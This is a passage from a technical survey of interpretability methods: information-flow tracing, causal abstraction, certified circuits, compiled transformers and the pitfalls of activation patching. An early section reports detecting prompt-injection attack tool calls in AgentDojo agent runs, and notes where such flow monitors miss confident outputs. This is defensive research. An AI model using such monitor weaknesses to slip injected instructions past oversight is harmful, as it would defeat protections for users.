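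This probably explains most of the disagreement between the two papers. Štorek and colleagues ranked the tokens of one prompt by their effect on one output token, so the factor p(1 − p) was the same for every token. Xu and colleagues compared scores from thousands of different calls, where p varies. In about a fifth of their Qwen3-8B outputs, the model gave its output token more than 99% of the probability. When they calibrated GIF to miss 5% of true flows on this model, every miss was in the most confident fifth of outputs.

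Xu and colleagues also applied the methods to an agent's runs on AgentDojo, the benchmark where GIF had done well. They scored the flow from the injected text into each tool call and checked whether calls that carried out an attack scored higher than the others. Sightline reached an AUROC of 0.846, and seven other methods, including GIF, ranged from 0.447 to 0.736. These scores also come from different calls, so the same explanation could also account for this result.

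Other differences may contribute. GIF's original form covers only the next token, but many of the outputs are longer. Summing its scores over 32 tokens helped on every model. Xu and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of each competing method. Even so, a regression using only the lengths of the texts and the number of inserted values had a macro-F1 of 64.0 to 65.6, about the same as GIF. GIF's scores therefore seem unsuitable for a fixed threshold across prompts, though still useful for finding the most influential part of a single prompt.

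Sightline is also weaker on confident outputs. When set to the same 5% miss rate, it missed 10.1% of the true flows in the most confident fifth of outputs. Setting a separate threshold for each confidence level reduces this problem. With these thresholds, Sightline still removes 42.5 to 61.0% of the false alarms at a 1% miss rate.

In the agent test, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% per run. None of the 34 attack calls got through under a policy that blocks any action with outside effects if it carries an untrusted label.

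### Which inputs, but not which algorithm

Sightline doesn't need access to the model that wrote the output, because it can use the attention of another model that processes the same prompt and output. Substituting another model changed macro-F1 by between −4.2 and +3.2 points across all twelve pairings of the four models. GIF also works with a substitute model. Using Qwen3 0.6B to analyse the runs of much larger models changed the F1 score for detecting attacks by at most 0.7 points.

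This is convenient for closed models, whose internal states outsiders can't see. But if a model with different weights gives almost the same answers, those answers can't depend much on how the original model computed its output. They mostly reflect a relationship between the prompt and the output that several models can detect.

In the indirect object identification task, for instance, a correct summary would list both names but wouldn't reveal the S-Inhibition heads or the Name Movers. A model that finds the answer in some other way would have the same summary. The Lean proofs don't verify the circuit either, because they bound how far any small change could spread, whereas verifying a circuit means proving what a particular model computes.

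### State-space layers

The routing bound also depends on attention being the only way to move information between positions. Hybrid models replace many attention layers with state-space layers such as Mamba2, which compress all past tokens into one running state. Each new token adds to this state and determines how much of its earlier contents to keep.

Information can therefore flow from a token in two ways. What the token writes reaches later positions through a routing weight, much as in attention. The token can also erase what came before it. If it multiplies the earlier contents by e⁻³, leaving about 5%, it changes every later output that would have used those contents, even if no later position uses what the token wrote. Xu and colleagues prove that removing the decay at that token would change the layer's output by (e³ − 1), or about 19, times the remaining earlier contribution. This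 erasure is an implicit flow that no routing weight measures. In attention, a token can also draw weight away from other tokens, but for small changes its own attention weight limits this effect.

Of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's 42 layers, 21 are Mamba2 layers and 4 are attention layers. Sightline reads only the attention layers, so the bound doesn't cover anything that passes through the Mamba2 layers. Sightline's macro-F1 was lowest on this model, at 81.1, and its lead over the best competing methods wasn't statistically significant. Given Nemotron's prompts and outputs, each of the three transformers identified the flows more accurately than Nemotron's own attention did.

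## Can a traced circuit be verified as an account of the computation?

A trace can show that certain inputs, heads and neurons affected an answer. The claim that the model runs a particular algorithm is stronger, because an algorithm specifies what each intermediate value is and how later steps use it. Two algorithms could use the same parts of a network but predict different answers when an experimenter changes one of those values.

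### Swapping an intermediate value

To add 27 and 64 by the method taught in schools, we first add the ones digits (7 + 4 = 11), write down 1 and carry 1. We then add the carry to the tens digits (2 + 6 + 1 = 9), which gives 91. In 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If we use that carry in 27 + 64 and change nothing else, the answer becomes 81.

A researcher who suspects that part of a language model's state holds the carry can use activation patching to make the same swap there between the two sums. This is called an interchange intervention. In ordinary patching, any large change in the answer shows that the site matters, but here the researcher predicts a specific answer, and only 81 counts as a success. The prediction can also separate similar hypotheses. The table shows what the model should answer for 27 + 64 if the site holds only the carry, and if it holds the whole sum of the ones digits.

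| Sum that supplies the value | Site holds the carry | Site holds the sum of the ones digits |
|---|---|---|
| 18 + 11 | 81 | 89 |
| 38 + 45 | 91 | 93 |

If the network and the algorithm agree under all such interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) brought this idea to neural networks from earlier work on causal models. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

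τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's values, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Trained networks rarely satisfy this perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how close they come by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

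Networks also rarely keep a value like the carry in neurons of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation of the state. The experimenter rotates the states from two runs, swaps a few of the new coordinates, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the predicted effects. In one test, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matching or both non-matching. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that no sets of neurons corresponded to those two intermediate results, but that coordinates of a rotated hidden layer did.

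### When the map does the work

If researchers allow any reversible map between the network's states and the algorithm's values, rather than only simple maps such as rotations, the test shows little about whether the network implements the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some reversible map matches the two. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each layer's state is different for every input, and that for each output, every layer has a state that can produce it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

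The reason is that the map could be an enormous lookup table. Each state identifies its input, so the table can list the algorithm's values for that input. After a swap, it can look up a state that makes the network give the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce the answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find nonlinear maps that match an algorithm to a network, even when the network can't do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Their algorithm for the task first determines whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then picks the right name. With a nonlinear map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an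 eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm to it with near-perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep the definition. They compare the theorem to an old argument in philosophy that, under loose enough rules, almost any physical object can count as running any program. On their view, a network that matches an algorithm under a complicated map does implement it in a minimal sense, because the map specifies exactly how to control the network. But the match explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to fit the map.

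One of the original experiments supports this reply: the nonlinear map for the IOI task failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that a learned map will generalize to other data. The maps did work on unseen sentences with familiar names, so a held-out test set from the same source is too weak a check.

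Another option is to require linear maps, but this could miss real variables if networks represent them nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly, but Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly represented causal variable in a pretrained language model.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate problem with linear maps. A map can join two directions that the model never connects, one that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. As a simplified example, suppose a state consists of two numbers, d and s. The number d is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the model ignores it. The model writes "is" when s is negative and "are" when s is positive. The number s is −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next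 to the counter".

A 45-degree rotation describes the same state by d + s and d − s, apart from a scaling factor:

| State | d | s | d + s | d − s | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| "woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| "man" with d + s from "woman" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The swap changes the verb because the rotation turned a difference in d into a change in s. The result looks as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, but the model contains no such rule.

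Sutter and colleagues found an implausible map of this kind for gender and verbs in Pythia-1B, then a more plausible one for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. Swaps like the one from 91 to 81 had a high success rate with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. But the direction that separated inputs with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The same carry signal could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, which doesn't fit any method of addition. Deleting both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter and colleagues note that other components might have compensated, so the deletion alone doesn't prove that the model never uses those directions. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, by contrast, the direction that separated the inputs could be aligned with the one that changed the output.

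### Checking the steps as well as the answers

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final answers, so a wrong account of the steps can score well. Abstract interpretation, a framework from program analysis, can compare two descriptions of a computation step by step. It runs a program on simplified descriptions of its values instead of on the values themselves. For example, an analysis might keep only the sign of each number. A positive number times a negative one is negative, but a positive plus a negative could have either sign, so the analysis records "unknown". The analysis can therefore cover infinitely many runs at once, though some of its answers will be vague. Abstract interpretation needs an abstraction function α, which turns 7 into "positive", and a concretisation function γ, which turns "positive" back into the numbers it stands for.

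Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, apply this to networks. Their α reads a human-readable value, such as a list of clauses, from the network's activations, and their γ writes typical activations for a given value. Suppose the network has steps t₁, t₂ and so on, and the proposed interpretation has matching steps h₁, h₂ and so on. One of their four axioms requires that

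α(state after tᵢ) = hᵢ(α(state before tᵢ))

The value read from the network's state after a step must equal the result of applying the interpretation's version of that step to the value read before it. The axioms differ in what is compared and in whether the interpretation covers one step or all steps so far.

| What must match | Interpretation of one step | Interpretation of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
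| The network's internal state | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The final output, after γ writes the interpretation's value into the network | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Testing all steps together matters because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the combined interpretation could be wrong on as many as 20%. The axioms allow a failure rate ε, which the researchers estimate from test inputs, so the result is statistical and, unlike that of classical abstract interpretation, doesn't cover every possible input.

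Palumbo and colleagues tested it on a two-layer transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables, and the model was right 99.76% of the time. In their interpretation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses. They interpret 34 neurons in the second layer as checking the formula against the 32 possible true/false assignments of five variables, with the model answering "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is strongly active.

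The parsing step matched the network's state on every test formula, and writing the interpretation's version of that state into the network changed about 4% of its answers. The paper compares two descriptions of the neurons. The simpler one lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The more complicated one uses decision trees, which can also express that some assignments make a neuron less active. The failure rates are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals.

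| Second step | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state doesn't match | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer changes after replacement | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description is better when judged only by the final answer, even though it is clearly worse at predicting which neurons are active. The extra axioms can catch this kind of mistake.

The results depend on what counts as a match. The parser gets a perfect score only if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause, which is reasonable because they mean the same thing. If order mattered, the failure rate would be 84.9%. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing interpretation of a transformer that does modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock). They found a perfect match for its middle step when they treated states with the same later effects as equal, but no matches when they compared the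 numbers rounded to one decimal place. If the standard is too loose, an interpretation can pass despite getting details wrong.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A proof can cover every input. Sampling can't, and running the model on every input soon becomes impossible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ask how much shorter a proof of a model's accuracy can be if it uses an explanation of how the model works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any other method.

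In one study, researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

With four numbers there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Checking them all gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that the model's scores are sums of contributions from a few separate paths, and that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the attention calculation with approximations based on the explanation. These proofs assume the worst case for whatever the explanation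 leaves out. The table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations and the average accuracy that each proof guarantees.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Shorter proof with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

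The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantees weaken quickly in the proofs after that, although the models' actual accuracy stays the same.

These proofs certify a model's accuracy, and the explanation is only a means of doing so. Checking every input gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding of the model. An explanation is supported by evidence when it yields a proof that is both short and tight. In line with this, the guarantees tended to be higher for models whose attention scores came closer to depending only on the size of each number.

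The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose a proof approximates each of four matrices that the model multiplies together. Each approximation may be very good, and the small errors mostly don't reinforce each other in practice, but without a known reason for this, the proof must assume the worst case. For the matrices that determine attention, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. This happened within a single attention head, so the problem is likely to be far worse in a deep network. Gross and colleagues suggest that proofs may have to be replaced by arguments about what typically happens.

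### Circuits with certificates

One can prove that a circuit agrees with a model, rather than proving how accurate the model is. A circuit that reproduces the model's output on sampled inputs may fail on slightly different ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a neural network verifier to rule this out. The verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and tries to prove that no input in the range produces that output.

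Verifiers normally examine one network, but here the question concerns two, the full model G and the circuit C. Hadad and colleagues therefore join them into a single network in which both receive the same input z. In the copy that represents the circuit, everything outside C is fixed at a constant, such as zero. The verifier then has to prove that

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ, for every z in the chosen region

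where f_C(z) and f_G(z) are the two outputs and δ is the largest difference allowed. The region contains every input within a small distance of some example, such as all the images that differ slightly from a given photo. They call this input robustness.

A circuit can also depend on the constants used for the missing parts, just as patching results depend on the corrupted prompt. To test this, the circuit and the full model are joined into one network and given different inputs. The circuit receives a fixed example x, while the full model receives any input z in the region and supplies its activations to the parts outside the circuit. The circuit must give nearly the same answer as the full model gives for x. This property, called patching robustness, covers every replacement value the model could produce from inputs in the region, rather than just zero or an average.

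The search for a circuit starts with the whole model and tries to remove one component at a time, much as ACDC does with edges, but it removes a component only if the verifier can certify what remains. A comparison search worked the same way but checked only sampled inputs. The experiment built 100 circuits for each of four image tasks, using neurons as components for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. The table shows how many of the circuits found with sampling were robust to input changes. All of the certified circuits were robust, since their search required it.

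| Task | Robust, from sampling | Components (sampling / certified) | Seconds (sampling / certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

The certified circuits had one to three more components on average, so sampling had missed a few parts that mattered. They also took thousands of times longer to find. The pattern was similar for patching robustness. Of the circuits found with zeros as replacement values, 38% to 58% passed, as did 33% to 63% of those found with averages. The certified circuits were about the same size, or slightly smaller on MNIST.

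### What makes a circuit minimal

Researchers usually want the smallest faithful circuit, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues explain this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁⊕x₂, v₅ = x₁⊕x₂, v₆ = x₂⊕x₂

The output is the exclusive-or (⊕) of all six components. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if the exclusive-or of its components is also x₂.

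| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

In the locally minimal example, removing v₂ alone leaves x₂⊕x₁, which is wrong, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is right. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore stop too early. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ has no such redundancy, but it is twice as large as the smallest circuit, v₁, and shares no component with it. v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₄ recover it from x₁ and x₁⊕x₂. A certificate of faithfulness and minimality therefore doesn't identify a unique account of the computation.

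Stronger kinds of minimality take more checks, and each check may be a slow call to the verifier. With n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in O(log n) checks, while guaranteeing local minimality can take O(n²).

A single pass through the components does guarantee a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that circuits with both kinds of robustness have this property under two conditions. The region for patching must include the region for inputs, and the model must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs in that region from a single input. The second condition is hard to meet. Even in the toy network, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, so mixing activations from two inputs can set one to 0 and the other to 1, which no single input can do.

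One way to look for the smallest faithful circuit is to find groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one member. The size of the smallest set containing a member of each group is then a lower limit on the circuit's size. The search covered only groups of up to three components. In some runs, a simpler search found a circuit as small as this limit, which proves that it was the smallest possible.

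All of these experiments used small vision networks. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale to larger models as verifiers improve, but they list transformers among the major remaining challenges for verification. A verifier would have to bound attention's query-key products and its softmax over the whole region. For language models, researchers would also have to choose a meaningful region. A certificate that covers small changes to the embeddings, as GIF's guarantee does, would provide little assurance about reworded prompts.

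### Transformers built from a known program

Another way to test tracing methods is to build a transformer whose algorithm is known in advance. RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some work on each position separately, as an MLP does, while others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

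For example, a program might compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An MLP writes 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, and a head averages these numbers by attending equally to all positions up to the current one. For the text "x a x b", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Since the program determines which component reads which value, a researcher can count the real connections a tracing method misses and the false ones it adds. Conmy and colleagues included compiled transformers in their tests of ACDC.

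A tracing method that fails on a model compiled from a known program has a clear fault. Success is less informative, because compiled models are tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so unrelated values don't overlap the way they do in trained models. It adds backup heads only if the program calls for them, and its models have no weak, half-useful connections left over from training. Testing on compiled models also can't establish whether trained models follow any program short enough to write down.

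Some researchers use ordinary training but also push the network towards a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by training a network until its interchange interventions match the algorithm's. The result is less artificial than a compiled model, and the experimenter still knows where each variable should be. But tests on models with known circuits don't always predict how methods compare on other models. In the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, Information Flow Routes matched EAP-IG on a model trained to contain a known circuit but did far worse on GPT-2 small.

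## When does patching miss or misplace an effect?

Unlike most compiled transformers, trained ones often contain backup components, which can make an important component appear to do nothing when it is patched. Activation patching can also attribute an effect to a state or direction that the model doesn't normally use.

### When either of two sites is enough

Suppose two heads, A and B, can each supply the answer, and the logit difference is

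4 × (A + B − AB)

A and B each equal 1 when the corresponding head writes its clean output and 0 when an experimenter has replaced that output with one from a corrupted run.

| A | B | Logit difference | Drop caused by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | – |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

This is the OR circuit again, where patching shows an effect only when both heads are patched together. Gradients miss the effect too, because the slope with respect to A is 4 × (1 − B), which is zero on the clean run, where B = 1. With three interchangeable heads, even patching two at a time would show no effect.

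Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. A set of 26 heads, the size of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, has about 67 million such terms. The interactions in that circuit are large. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with those from three-name prompts lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit's heads have been replaced, the other heads push towards the wrong name, so replacing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

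The same paper gives an exact expression for the disagreement between the two basic patching tests, corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted one. If Y is the logit difference and M is the component, then

effect of corrupting M − effect of restoring M = Y(clean) − Y(clean, M corrupted) − Y(corrupted, M restored) + Y(corrupted)

The effects of restoring and corrupting a component M differ by the interaction between M and everything that bypasses it. Restoring Name Mover head 9.9 has an effect of 2.575 and corrupting it only 0.294, so the head ranks first by restoring and twelfth by corrupting. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 when corrupted, but only one does when restored, because the corrupted prompt has three different names and so no repetition for them to detect. Running both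 tests catches heads that either test alone would miss, but it can't show which components are interacting.

Detecting interactions between components requires patching them in groups, and the results don't always match a component's label. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the Name Movers, the effect of backup head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers had about the same effect with or without the Name Movers. In 99 of 129 compiled test programs, the interactions between single components and their bypasses were practically zero, so a tracing method can do well on such programs even if it can't handle interactions.

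### Later layers that make up for a missing one

In the table, B writes the same thing whether or not A is there. In trained models, later components can also change what they write after an experimenter removes an earlier one, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured how much each attention layer added directly to the logit of the model's top token, then how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In most cases the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although it should have fallen by at least that much, since removing a layer may also disrupt the layers above it.

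Two responses caused this. Removing attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute more, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less. Together, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where they were strongest. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backup heads, but this model was trained without dropout, so it can't be the only cause.

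Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text, in several families of models, when they removed single heads. They define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model predicted better without the head.

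Some of this requires no response from any head or MLP. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. A head that supports the answer tends to write in a similar direction to the rest of the vector. Removing it makes the vector shorter, S falls to S′, and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

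Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Using a logit difference reduces this problem because the difference is usually smaller than the logit itself. If the difference is 3, the first term is 0.06 instead of 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. S fell on 91% of them when the head's output came from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Across many layers and models, they estimate that rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call this figure directional rather than precise. (Their summary gives 30% as a share of the self-repair instead, which is a different quantity.)

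Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron in the final MLP canceled at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. "Repair" may be misleading here, since no other component has replaced the head's function. The head's direct effect of 1 and its total effect of 0.3 are both correct, so a researcher has to decide which one a claim is about.

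Rushing and Nanda suggest reducing these distortions by freezing the normalisation factor, replacing outputs with ones from other text rather than zeros, or using path patching. They worry less about circuit discovery than about precise effect sizes. Because self-repair is usually partial, a very important head still stands out after losing much of its measured effect, but a borderline one may be left out of the circuit.

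### States that no prompt produces

A patched run mixes states from two prompts, and the mixture may be unlike anything the model produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a disc in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states for some kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

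They also measured the problem in experiments with three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of states, rebuilding a state with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping coordinates with distributed alignment search (DAS). In all three, the altered states were further from the natural states than the natural states were from each other.

This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates something that natural inputs never activate. In a toy network from the same paper, the outputs of three units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. An experimenter tries to turn a class B state into a class A state by adding the average difference between the classes.

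| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input plus the average difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patch changes the answer to A, as intended, but it works through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Anyone who looks only at the answer would think the patch had used the network's normal route. A patch can also seem harmless on the tested prompts but change the answer in an untested context.

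As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the DAS rotation with a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same values for the relevant variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less successful. On artificial data, rotations trained with the penalty also worked better on classes that weren't used in training. Smaller differences don't rule out hidden routes, so Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how much patched states differ from natural ones and repeating the experiment in different contexts.

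### Patching a single direction

Unnatural states are a particular risk when researchers patch one direction within a state instead of the whole state. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is how far a state extends along it, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

patched state = state on B + (p on A − p on B) × v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the answer even if the model makes no use of the information that the patch seems to transfer. It happens when v combines two unrelated directions, as in the rotation that appeared to link a subject's gender to a plural verb:

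v = (disconnected + dormant) / √2

The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the two prompts, but this difference doesn't affect any later computation in the model. Changing the activation along the dormant direction can change the answer, but its value there is the same on both prompts. The patch uses the difference along the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one.

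MLPs have many disconnected directions. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity never reach it. In the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that carried the same information and passed further tests. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

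Their result may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing showed little effect. Patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit that ROME makes, so an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

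The first objection has merit because a real feature spread over many neurons will usually have some part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Finding a disconnected part therefore doesn't discredit a direction. A more useful check is to delete that part and patch again. If the direction is illusory, only the dormant part would remain, and the patch would do nothing because the two prompts don't differ along it. A direction that the model really uses should keep its effect.

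### Combinations that single patches never reach

Even if every patched state is natural and nothing repairs itself, patching one site at a time tests only some combinations of states. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* works out what this leaves undecided. Suppose head A feeds head B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. Both are 0 on the clean run, and B normally copies A, so b = a. Here are two invented hypotheses about how the outputs change the logit difference:

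additive: a + b

interacting: a + b + a(b − a)

| Experiment | a | b | Additive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A and hold B at its clean output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a, which is true of every state in the first three rows. Single-site patching produces only states that meet one of these conditions, so it cannot distinguish the two hypotheses.

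The paper counts how much patching one site at a time leaves undetermined when the connections are affine (a multiple plus a constant) and the hypotheses are polynomials of degree three or less. With two sites, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients. Patching each site separately traces two lines through the space of states. Along each line, the polynomial becomes a cubic in one variable, which has 4 coefficients. The lines share the clean state, so the data determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities and leave 3 of the 10 dimensions (30%) undetermined. With five sites, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and the data determine 16 quantities, leaving 71.4% of the dimensions undetermined. Patching all the sites together, with four different values for each, would determine every coefficient.

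Among other connections, a normalisation step can hide only polynomials of degree five or more, and a softmax or a gate can hide none. These proofs cover idealised connections. The researchers also examined 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In these runs, single-site patching could in principle detect every cubic difference, because B's recomputed output scatters around the line instead of lying exactly on it. But the evidence was often weak, because in 171 runs the interaction term predicted from the connection was over ten times larger, in mean square, when both sites were patched together than when only one was. The researchers chose this analysis after inspecting the runs. It shows how visible such an interaction would be, but doesn't establish that the models contain one.

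To measure an interaction directly, they propose the four-point contrast

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

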